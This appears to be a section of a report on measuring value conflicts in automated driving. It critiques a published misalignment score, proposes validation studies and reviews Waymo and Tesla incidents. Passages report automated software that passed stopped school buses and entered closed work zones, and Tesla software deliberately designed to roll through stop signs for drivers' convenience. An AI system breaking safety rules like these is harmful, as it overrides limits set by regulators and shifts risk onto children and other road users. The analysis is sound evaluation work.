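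Voting works better when people are choosing a single quantity, such as the gap to leave when passing a cyclist. Suppose five people want 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.5 metres, and each likes a gap less the further it is from their ideal. The median, 1.5 metres, beats any other gap in a two-way vote. The median is also hard to manipulate. If the last person demands 10 metres instead, the average rises from 1.6 to 3.1 metres, but the median stays at 1.5.

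The result still depends on who votes. In Krügel and Uhl's sample, 93% had a driving licence and 78% drove regularly. A majority made up of drivers could choose a gap that suits them, and cyclists would have to live with the consequences. Giving each party one vote protects the cyclists, but then someone has to decide what counts as a party.

### People whom surveys leave out

Krügel and Uhl surveyed people aged 18 to 69, which excludes children and many of the oldest and frailest road users. All the participants in the British workshops were adults too. Golchoubian and colleagues asked adults, rather than children, about the golf cart's interaction with children. Online surveys also miss people without internet access.

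Some of these gaps are easy to fix. A ten-year-old who cycles to school can say which of two passing cars was more frightening. Toddlers can't answer such questions, and a parent is an imperfect substitute because the same parent may want more caution when standing at the kerb and less when riding in a car that is running late. For people who can't answer, it seems better to limit the risk a car may impose on them, based on injury data and how children behave near roads, and not to let other people's preferences override that limit.

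### Evidence that would favour one source

The most useful study would have the same people ride in the car as it passes a cyclist, then cycle while it passes them, with half doing this in the opposite order. If their preferred gap barely changed, it would matter less whom a company surveyed. If it changed a lot, passenger surveys would be a poor basis for setting the gap. Reed and colleagues propose a safer version, in which people watch controlled simulations and rate how acceptable the driving is. Researchers should also ask the questions in both text and video, since a preference that reverses between formats can't justify a weight.

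Another study could test whether specialists disagree with the public because they know more. Researchers could tell members of the public how risky it is to cross into an empty lane and how cyclists feel about being followed, then ask them again about crossing the solid line. If their opposition weakened, that would be a reason to trust the specialists on this point. If it did not, the disagreement would probably be about how much lawful driving matters, and an engineer's opinion on that should count no more than anyone else's.

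Learning from recorded driving needs a different check. Researchers could show drivers recordings of themselves passing cyclists and ask whether they would want a whole fleet to drive that way, then ask those cyclists the same question. Recordings that both groups endorsed would be much better training data than recordings of ordinary traffic.

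## Whether one score for driving can be trusted

Even with good data on what people want, someone has to decide whether to combine it into a single score. A single score lets a company track changes from one software release to the next, and lets a city compare two districts without reading hundreds of descriptions of awkward encounters. Calculating it also requires someone to write down the parties, their goals and how much they care about them, where others can check this information.

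The misalignment score is a good test case for whether a single total can be trusted, because Kierans and colleagues published all the inputs to their driving case and anyone can redo the calculation with a calculator. The regroupings, extra populations and hypothetical designs below are new calculations from those inputs, not results from their paper.

### Where one area ends and the next begins

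The case compares a vehicle and a pedestrian in eight problem areas. With a conflict value of 1, the pedestrian collision scores 0.70 and the other seven areas average 0.14, which gives 0.21 overall. But nothing in the model requires those eight areas. If someone groups the seven lesser areas into one that carries their mean, the score becomes

(0.70 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.42

The score doubles, although nobody's goals or priorities have changed.

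The grouping can also change which of two designs gets the better (lower) score. Suppose design A halves the conflict value for avoiding a pedestrian collision, while design B halves the value in each of the other seven areas.

| Areas in the average | Original | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, as published | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Ten, with pedestrian collisions split into day, dusk and night | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
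| Three: pedestrian collisions, other collisions, the remaining five events | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Two: pedestrian collisions, everything else | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Design B wins with the published areas, and design A wins with the other three groupings. Comparing designs is probably the safest use of the score, but a company that chose its areas after seeing the results could still choose which design wins.

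Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that problem areas are hard to define, particularly when they combine smaller areas or depend on one another. Dependence causes the most trouble in driving. Suppose one area is the passenger's arrival time, the other is the space the car leaves the cyclist, and each person has a goal only in their own area. The model compares goals only within an area and counts a missing goal as no conflict, so the score is 0 even on a narrow road where the car cannot satisfy both people. If there is instead a single area, how to pass the cyclist, the passenger wants to pass now and the cyclist wants the car to wait, so the score is 1 with full weights.

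For driving, the areas should be choices the car faces rather than concerns people have. The model handles mixed feelings by splitting an area whenever one person holds conflicting goals in it, but this turns a choice back into separate concerns. Kierans and colleagues suggest recombining the parts into a final judgement but leave the method to future work.

The driving case has a related problem. It gives both parties the same goals but assumes that they clash over how to achieve them. Listing means such as braking or swerving as goals would remove the contradiction. Researchers could then estimate the conflict value as the share of recorded encounters in which no available trajectory gave both parties what they wanted. If that share were 5%, the vehicle and pedestrian would score 0.01 instead of 0.21. The published values of 0.5 and 1 are more plausible for the simulated emergency than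 for an ordinary crossing.

### How many agents count

Giving every agent the same chance of selection treats individual people fairly, but a regulator acts for millions of them. In a population of 1,000, a single regulator appears in 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs, or 0.2%. If everyone else wanted cars to ignore solid lines and only the regulator objected, the score would be 0.002 even with every weight at its maximum. In a group of four, the regulator would appear in half the pairs, and the score would be 0.5.

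It is also unclear what counts as one agent. The simulated population of 500 vehicles and 500 pedestrians scores 0.11. If all 500 vehicles run the same company's software, someone could reasonably count them as a single agent with one set of goals. Only 500 of the remaining 125,250 pairs of agents would then include the software, and the score would fall below 0.001, even though pedestrians would still meet the same cars.

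The meaning of a score also depends on the size of the population, because the maximum for two opposed goals is 1 for a pair but only about 0.5 for a large population. Kierans and colleagues tell readers to treat scores approaching 0.5 as high misalignment when there are two goals. That guidance works for a city but not for a street encounter, because a score of 0.42 is close to the maximum for a large population but less than half the maximum for a pair.

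This problem hardly arose in the model's original setting, where Dori-Hacohen and colleagues studied voters and poll respondents. They mention in a footnote that the exact method of drawing pairs matters little except in extremely small populations. A correction like their rescaling, which gives an even split a score of 1, would help here. Dividing the evenly split driving population's score by the maximum for its size raises it from 0.11 to 0.21, the same as for the pair. The correction does not help the lone regulator, whose score is low because the regulator is outnumbered.

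### Power, exposure and absent parties

Suppose a passenger, an operator and a regulator agree that the car may pass cyclists very closely, so their conflict score is 0. Adding a cyclist who objects raises the score to 0.5 if every weight is 1 and the cyclist's conflict with each of the others is 1. If a survey then records the cyclist as indifferent, with a weight of 0, the score returns to 0. But the cyclist might seem indifferent because they are a child who does not understand the danger, or an adult who gave up complaining years ago.

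The weights measure how much each party cares, not how much harm each could suffer. If a pedestrian who could lose a leg has a weight of 0.9 and a passenger who could lose a minute has a weight of 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.6. Swapping the weights also gives 0.6, so the score does not show who cares more or who would get hurt.

Kierans and colleagues state that their model ignores hierarchy and power, and that it does not consider whether an agent's actions turn out well or badly for that agent. Both omissions matter on a road, where the operator can change the software and the passenger can cancel the ride, but a cyclist can do neither. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) divides the people around an AI system into those who build, regulate, sell or use it and those whom it affects. LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment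 where the two groups do not overlap. A population drawn only from the first group could score close to 0 even in those cases.

### What better reporting can fix

If the company publishes the results for each area and each pair of parties, readers can see many of these problems. The score for one passenger and one cyclist does not change when more pedestrians arrive, and readers can see whether the regulator objects, no matter how many people outnumber it.

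The conflict values and the weights should also appear separately. Jang and colleagues, who developed the earlier model of controversy, plotted disagreement and importance on two axes to show which topics were high on both. The misalignment score instead multiplies conflict by weight within each pair. A contribution of 0.25 can therefore come from complete opposition on a matter that both parties weight at 0.25, or from a slight conflict over one that both weight fully. An engineer would probably handle these two cases differently.

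Defining the parties and areas before collecting data would stop a company from choosing the grouping that suits it. Publishing a range of scores would show how much the result still depends on judgement. For the vehicle and pedestrian, the two published conflict values and the four groupings in the table give scores from 0.11 to 0.42. A company comparing designs should also check that the same design does better across the range. In the example above it does not, so it is more useful to report that design A reduces conflict over pedestrian collisions and design B reduces it elsewhere. Engineers could still use the total as an alarm and check the table when it rises suddenly.

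Better reporting can't fix an incomplete list of parties. Somebody has to go and find the people who are missing.

### Which faults other scores share

Developers also choose the weights in the Delft trajectory score and in the Munich risk cost. Any total across parties assumes that their losses are comparable. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a theoretical paper on coordination among agents, makes this a formal condition, under which adding up losses is meaningful only if someone has declared the scales comparable. Collision harm comes closest to meeting this condition, though the Munich planner meets it less fully because it adds penalties for delay and discomfort.

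Averaging can hide a bad experience. The misalignment score averages over pairs, so one serious dispute has little effect on it when many other pairs have no serious dispute. The Delft score averages over time, so a frightening pass has little effect when most of the drive is calm. The Munich planner uses each person's worst moment but then averages across people, which can still hide one person's bad experience.

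The methods differ more in how they treat people who were not consulted. The balance term in the Delft score covers only the parties someone listed. A risk calculation includes everyone the sensors detect, even if nobody has asked what they want. If the passenger, operator and regulator all agreed that the car could pass cyclists closely, the calculation would still show a higher risk to the cyclist.

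Dividing the subject differently distorts the misalignment score most. Risks add up, so 20 equally severe collisions per million passes still total 20 when an analyst splits them into 12 by day and 8 by night. In the Delft score, each party's reasons share a fixed total weight, so an extra reason for the passenger dilutes only the passenger's other reasons. In the misalignment score, an extra problem area dilutes every other area for everyone. The effect of headcount is also specific to the misalignment score. In the Delft example, the policymaker keeps a third of the influence however many cyclists are on the road.

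The Delft score still depends on which reasons its designers include. The specialists in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* gave a wider range of reasons for overtaking the cyclist, including efficiency, comfort and dealing with other people, than for following her. A score that counted each reason equally might therefore favour overtaking just because people describe its benefits in more ways.

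### Whether degrees of misalignment are measurable at all

LaCroix raises a more basic objection that would apply even to a complete and carefully reported score. Any objective an engineer writes down is a stand-in for what people want. To measure the gap between the two, the engineer would also have to write down what people want, and anyone who could do that would use it as the objective. He concludes that measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle for sufficiently complex objectives. He accepts that alignment comes in degrees and that it may be measurable for simple, well-specified tasks.

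The argument seems too strong for driving. A cyclist can say which of two passes frightened her more without being able to write a formula for a good pass, and a researcher can check whether a score agrees with her. Her answers give evidence of the gap between the score and what she wants. Researchers can also use them to improve the score, which is a reason to keep measuring and doesn't make the measurement circular. The argument applies slightly differently to the misalignment score, which compares agents' goals with one another rather than with a true objective. It still applies to that score's inputs, because a survey answer is also a stand-in for what the person wants.

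LaCroix is more persuasive about the effects of relying on a benchmark. He draws on work showing that benchmarks shape what researchers regard as progress. If a company tunes its cars to lower a conflict score that leaves out noise and splashing, the score gives it no reason to reduce either. He would rather ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides. Unlike a single total, a table with a row for each party helps answer the second question.

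### How an existing driving score compares with human judgement

No published study appears to have tested the misalignment score against real driving. The nearest evidence concerns the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), a common measure of how well a planner drives. Like the misalignment score, it combines the concerns of several parties in one number, though it does not measure conflict between them. EPDMS rates a short planned path, typically four seconds long, from 0 to 1. The score is a weighted average of time to collision, progress, lane-keeping and comfort, multiplied by penalties for serious faults such as causing a collision or running a red light.

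In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) first applied the score to recordings of trained human drivers, who averaged only 0.90 on the test routes. The drivers lost the most points on progress and lane-keeping. A driver who stays more than half a metre from the centre of the lane for over two seconds gets 0 for lane-keeping, even when moving over to leave room for a stopped vehicle.

The researchers then selected 1,166 pairs of paths in which these two measures seemed likely to mislead, and the lead author picked the better path in each. EPDMS matched his choice in 41% of pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Because the researchers looked for difficult cases, this figure does not apply to ordinary driving. He was also the only annotator, and the researchers did not measure whether others would agree with him.

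Song and colleagues trained an AI evaluator that agreed with the annotator in 76% of pairs. He preferred the recorded human's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always choosing that path would have matched him 78% of the time. This test can't really distinguish an evaluator that judges driving well from one that guesses which path the human driver took.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested EPDMS differently, using 1,083 short clips of recorded driving that annotators had labelled reasonable or unreasonable in context. These clips also came from scenes in which human driving had scored badly. Given one reasonable and one unreasonable clip, EPDMS ranked the reasonable one higher about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's own evaluator reached 79%. It uses an AI model to decide which rules make sense in the scene and ordinary code to do the measurement.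 For example, it can ignore lane-keeping when a car moves around roadworks.

Sun and colleagues scored eight planners with both EPDMS and their own evaluator, and the rankings differed only in the order of third and fourth place. A score that does badly on difficult scenes may therefore still rank whole systems sensibly. But their evaluator uses the same rules as EPDMS and only switches some of them off, so the two were always likely to agree.

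Sun and colleagues also removed 304 of the earlier study's pairs because the preference seemed ambiguous. In many of them, both paths were safe and nearly equivalent. Removing such pairs makes sense when testing a measure of driving quality, but a test of a conflict score should keep any pair on which people disagree because of their roles, since the score is meant to detect those disagreements.

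### Reliability, validity and a study that would test the score

A measure is *reliable* if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or a different person applies it. It is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A camera's count of how often cars cross a solid line could be very reliable, but it would not be a valid measure of cyclists' fear. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, makes the same distinction.

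According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a valid measure covers the whole subject, not only what is easy to measure, and does not track unrelated things. The driving case covers its subject poorly, because its eight events do not include a close but legal pass or a long wait behind a bicycle. The population score also tracks the number of agents, which has little to do with how badly any two of them conflict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) includes prediction among its tests of validity, so a valid conflict score should help predict what people do when they feel that a car has treated them badly.

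A study could start with 600 encounters from real traffic. In 200 of them, someone complained, intervened in the driving, or refused to continue the ride or cross in front of the car. The other 400 would come from the same streets and times of day, but none of these things would have happened in them. A random sample would probably contain too few complaints to be useful. Before looking at the encounters, the researchers would publish their list of parties, the choices that define each problem area, and the formula.

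Three passengers, three cyclists or pedestrians, and three people with experience in regulation would then judge each encounter. They would work separately, without knowing how the encounter ended. Each would say what they wanted the car to do and how much it mattered to them. Engineers would work out which of those wishes the car could have satisfied together, and the conflict values would come from their findings.

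The researchers should measure agreement within each role. Disagreement among cyclists about the same pass makes the data less reliable, whereas the conflict score is meant to measure disagreement between roles, such as cyclists and passengers. The questions should also be specific. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues note that people have trouble agreeing on whether a topic is "controversial", and agreeing on what counts as "conflict" would probably be no easier.

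Two driving studies show what can go wrong with raters. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people rated activations of automatic emergency brakes, and all three agreed in over two-thirds of cases. The paper suggests that they might have agreed more often if they had seen video from the car instead of boxes moving on a map. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it treats 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value. The proposed study could use the same threshold. *TriDrive* (2026) planned to use two raters who could not see each other's judgements, but replaced them with a committee of five that entered joint answers, so nobody can estimate how well its raters agreed.

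The grouping of areas can change the result even when raters agree perfectly, so a second team should draw up its own list of areas and recalculate the scores. If the two teams ranked the encounters very differently, the total would be unreliable.

The main test would be whether the 200 encounters with complaints, interventions or refusals score higher than the rest, first in the original city and then in another. The researchers should compare the score with the worst single problem area and with simpler measures, such as the smallest gap, the car's speed and the time spent waiting. If the smallest gap predicted people's reactions just as well, the extra work of collecting goals and weights would be hard to justify. The researchers could also use the same recordings to test the Delft score, since Suryana and colleagues call for research on whether people feel that a car responds to their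 reasons.

The researchers would need to analyse the outcomes separately for each party, because passengers can complain more easily than people outside the car. They could interview cyclists shortly after a car passes them, or give people who cycle regularly a button to press when a passing car feels too close. Collecting passengers' reactions is already practical. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, report field studies in real traffic with 144 participants and an app for rating the experience as it happened. If a conflict score predicted passengers' complaints but not cyclists' reactions, it would mostly measure customer satisfaction.

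## What conflicts in robotaxi service show about measurement and design

Robotaxi companies measure how their cars drive on public roads, but the figures they publish are mostly about crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes a web page comparing its cars with human drivers, and outside researchers have made their own comparison. School-bus cameras, police officers and recall reports provide evidence too, often about incidents that didn't involve a crash.

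### Crash rates against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares how many crashes they had with how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The last row is Waymo's published rates multiplied by its mileage.

| Crashes with an injury | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
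| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All types | 1,023 | 182 | −82% |

Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that every operator must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of local traffic, weighted toward the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a comparison.

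Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, handled unreported crashes differently. They read operators' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors. Over about 50 million miles, 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes met or possibly met that test. That rate, 1.28 crashes per million miles, is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. They also left out freeways.

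Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. They also point out that 31 of the 64 cars were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

The two analyses differ sharply on cyclists. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were in crashes with cyclists 1.19 times as often as human drivers' cars, but this estimate is based on three crashes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data are consistent with anything from a rate 62% lower than that of human drivers to one more than three times as high.

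The analyses differ mostly in their crash rates for human drivers. Dividing Waymo's figures by its mileage gives 0.03 cyclist crashes per million miles for its cars and 0.24 for humans. Teoh and colleagues report 0.06 for Waymo and 0.05 for humans. Waymo's human baseline is nearly five times as high as theirs, although it counts only crashes with injuries.

A likely reason is that San Francisco accounts for 32% of Waymo's miles in the institute's study but only 12% of the human miles. If cyclists are more common on San Francisco's streets than in greater Phoenix or Los Angeles, the pooled human rate is too low for a fair comparison. Waymo's weighting by district corrects for this, so its figure is probably closer to the truth. Still, any reported crash reduction for cyclists depends mostly on the choice of baseline.

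### How an average can hide one party's loss

Crashes with cyclists account for only 65 of the roughly 1,023 injury crashes expected of human drivers. If Waymo's cars had doubled that number to 130 instead of cutting it to nine, their total would have been about 303, still 70% below the human figure. A company could truthfully publish that overall reduction even though its cars injured cyclists in twice as many crashes. Separate rows for pedestrians and cyclists make such an increase visible, and Waymo deserves credit for publishing them.

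More detailed crash records would not help with incidents in which nobody crashes. When a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus without hitting the children, it adds to the company's mileage but not to its crash count, which very slightly improves the crash rate.

### Driving past stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Children, their parents and the bus driver all want every vehicle to wait. Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor filters the footage, and the district's police decide what counts as a violation. By mid-January 2026, the police had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag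 Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

Waymo designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released a version that predicted other road users' behaviour differently. With this version, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Waymo's engineers traced this error in October, after violations had increased, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Their fix stops the car from giving the bus's progress priority over staying stopped. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November and issued a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

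Rakow and colleagues would call this a believed conflict. It looks like a value conflict because the software set one party's progress against another's safety. But the bus would not move until the children were on or off, and its driver had put out the stop arm to hold traffic back, so waiting suited everybody outside the car. The car's passenger had no legitimate claim to pass.

Austin recorded more violations after the fix, on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes the last of these in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past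 while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

That was a factual mistake, and no order of priorities would have prevented it, but a different rule for using the assistant's answer might have. The car could ask a second person before it accepts a "no", because a wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" only delays the car by a few seconds.

### What the bus cameras could and could not settle

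The district and the company also disagreed about how bad the record was. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told Fox 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, 2026) that 24 violations looked small compared with the more than 7,000 by all vehicles. But about 98% of people who received one violation that semester did not receive a second.

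His comparison treats Waymo's whole fleet as one driver, which is unfair as a measure of frequency because a fleet meets far more buses than any one person does. It is a fairer way to measure learning, since Waymo can correct every car with one update, while the city has to teach human drivers by fining them individually.

Waymo replied that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. This figure is relevant to children's safety in general, but it does not measure how the cars behave around buses. A better measure would be how often the cars illegally pass the stopped buses they encounter, compared with human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses, but the recall report gives no rates.

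Austin also had a real value conflict over when the cars should operate. On 20 November the district's lawyer demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The pause would have covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Waymo disagreed. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to. The car that passed the bus on 12 January did so at 7:55 in the morning, so Waymo was still operating in those hours.

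If the cars stop, passengers lose their rides to work and the operator loses fares, but if they continue, children bear the risk while Waymo tests its fix. The cameras could show how often the cars broke the law, but not how much inconvenience to passengers would justify accepting a given number of violations. The cameras might still have helped find a compromise. The district knows where and when its buses stop, so Waymo could have avoided those streets at those times and kept serving the rest of the city.

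In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays.

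### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car dropped off a passenger by an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and drove away empty. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing on the other side of the street and ran across between two vehicles. The Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. It had been travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

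Waymo said the car detected the girl at once and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. It estimated from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car reacted much better than a person would have. The conflict came earlier, over how slowly the car should pass a line of cars with children getting out of them, because once the girl was visible, stopping suited everyone.

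A rough calculation shows why this matters. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs depends on the difference between the squares of its speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 uses up

17² − 6² = 253

and stopping completely from 15 mph uses up only 15² = 225. A car that started braking at the same point, just as hard, but from 15 mph would probably have stopped short of her. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds per hundred metres.

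This calculation relies on hindsight and rounded speeds, and one crash is not enough to set a fleet's speed. But it expresses the trade-off in units a parent could discuss. The car had no passenger, so the two-second delay would have affected only Waymo, its next customer and whoever was driving behind, and they had little at stake.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, raises the same issue. The agency wants to know whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools. The comparison with an attentive driver concerns what happens after a child appears, so it does not answer these questions. The NTSB's preliminary report records no change to the software. To define a value-aligned operational design domain for school streets, someone at Waymo would have had to choose a speed and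 write down the reasons.

### Closed lanes and police on the freeway

Construction workers want closed lanes to stay empty. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars entered freeway work zones 13 times, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. In six cases, in Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the zone and drove past signs closing the ramp. In the other seven, in San Francisco, they drove between the cones into a closed lane because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists both causes.

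The Phoenix cases are failures of perception. The San Francisco cases could involve a genuine conflict if a car moved towards people on foot to protect its passenger from fast traffic. But a car can usually slow down instead, which protects both. Passengers did not gain from the error either. Elliot Slade, who rode through a San Francisco work zone in May with his fiancée while police chased the car, told CBS News he had thought they were going to die.

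Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It restricted freeway driving until it had a software fix, as NHTSA confirmed in its reply to the recall. It resumed freeway service later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The police wanted to keep control of the road, while any passenger in the car would have saved perhaps a minute. This counts as a value conflict inside the software only if the software recognised that the police were holding back traffic.

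On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. Before the DMV lifts the ban, it wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News, 2026, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

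Waymo pointed out that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. Potter contrasts the ban with the company's 82% reduction in injury crashes, but the ban is consistent with that figure, which excludes freeways. A regulator that waited for enough freeway crashes to calculate a rate would leave construction workers at risk in the meantime.

### Giving police and firefighters their own measure

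Robotaxis also get in the way of police and firefighters on ordinary streets. In Nashville, an officer had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. California's DMV adopted new rules in April 2026, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules require operators to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also electronically direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

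These limits measure one party's interest directly. If a firefighter waits five minutes for a robotaxi to move, the delay can be timed even though it doesn't appear in any crash rate. The rules also settle a value conflict openly, by putting emergency officials' requests ahead of passengers'. A passenger cannot reach an address inside the cleared area, however urgent the trip.

The rules also fill a gap in enforcement, because an officer who stopped a driverless car had no driver to fine. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a "notice of AV noncompliance", as *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains. The notices hold the company responsible and could also become a useful record of conflicts outside the view of school bus cameras. They still won't include anything officers don't see, such as a close but legal pass.

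### Rolling stops and passenger-selected driving styles

Tesla once deliberately put a driver's convenience ahead of a traffic rule. Cars testing its Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver must supervise, could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. They did this only if they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the function.

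The software detected the stop sign and, as its designers intended, broke the regulator's rule to save the driver a couple of seconds. Tesla's conditions kept the risk low, at least when the sensors worked, so a planner that compared only risks might well have allowed the maneuver, but a rulebook that ranked stopping above saving time would never have done so. NHTSA in effect imposed that ranking without waiting for a crash.

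Passengers can still select driving styles, though the rolling stop is gone. By late 2025, Tesla's styles ranged from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often, and NHTSA had asked the company about "Mad Max". Some choices are harmless, such as gentler acceleration, which mostly affects the people in the car. But a passenger who picks higher speeds or smaller gaps also changes the risk to strangers, who get no say. It would be more defensible to let passengers choose only among trajectories that meet the limits protecting everyone else.

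### The school-bus case under five methods

The school-bus recall is a good test of the five methods because its cause is public and the software change that triggered it has a known date. The table shows how each method might have handled the August release.

| Method | Input it needs | What it would report | Warning before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment score | Goals and weights of the child, the district, the bus driver and the software | How far the software's goal clashes with the others' | Unlikely |
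| Reason scores | Formulas for what the child and the regulator want near a stopped bus | Both scores falling as the car moves off | Yes, in a simulated encounter |
| Risk comparison | The chance that a child steps out, and the likely harm | A higher risk to children | Only if it covers children the sensors cannot see |
| Rulebook | Rules for staying stopped and for not blocking buses, with their order | Which rule gave way | Yes, if the list includes both rules |
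| Conflict search during design | A model of the encounter that includes the car's mistaken beliefs | Situations in which the car drives on | Yes, if engineers repeat it for the new release |

Suppose the misalignment score covers one child, the district, the bus driver and the software, each with full weight. If the software's goal is to clear the way and the other three want it to wait, three of the six pairs conflict completely and the score is 0.5. But the feature for clearing the way already existed before August and had caused no known trouble at school buses until then. Waymo's release changed the car's predictions but not its goals, so scoring the goals would have given the same number before and after it. Most engineers would also have recorded the software's goal as obeying the law, which gives a score of zero.

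The risk comparison can miss the children who matter most, because the Munich planner calculates risk for the road users it detects, and a child walking in front of a bus may be hidden from a car on the other side. According to Waymo's recall report, the sensors designed to avoid people kept working while the cars passed the buses. That lowers the calculated risk, but the law makes drivers wait partly because they cannot see every child. A planner could add imaginary pedestrians wherever its view is blocked, but the result would then depend heavily on how many it added.

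A reason score would work well here if its designers accounted for school buses. The regulator's score in the published Delft example depends only on how far the car is over the centre line, so a car that passed a school bus within its own lane would keep a perfect 1. If the score included a term for stop arms, it would drop as soon as the car moved.

The rulebook fits the recall most closely, since Waymo's remedy amounts to reordering two rules. Writing both rules down would have raised the question of what the car should do when a bus is loading children but also seems to be waiting for the car to move. A search for conflicts could find the same situation without anyone thinking of it first, if the model includes the possibility that the car mispredicts what the bus will do.

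None of the methods would have caught the 12 January incident if they modeled only the car. They would also have to model the remote assistant, including the chance that the assistant gives a wrong answer.

### From a measured conflict to a changed car

Waymo began updating its cars 44 days after the first known case of the bus error. Its own monitoring picked up that case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed for a bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October, a safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and the first cars received it on 5 November. The cars already had the new software by the time Waymo filed the recall, so the recall mostly put the change on public record.

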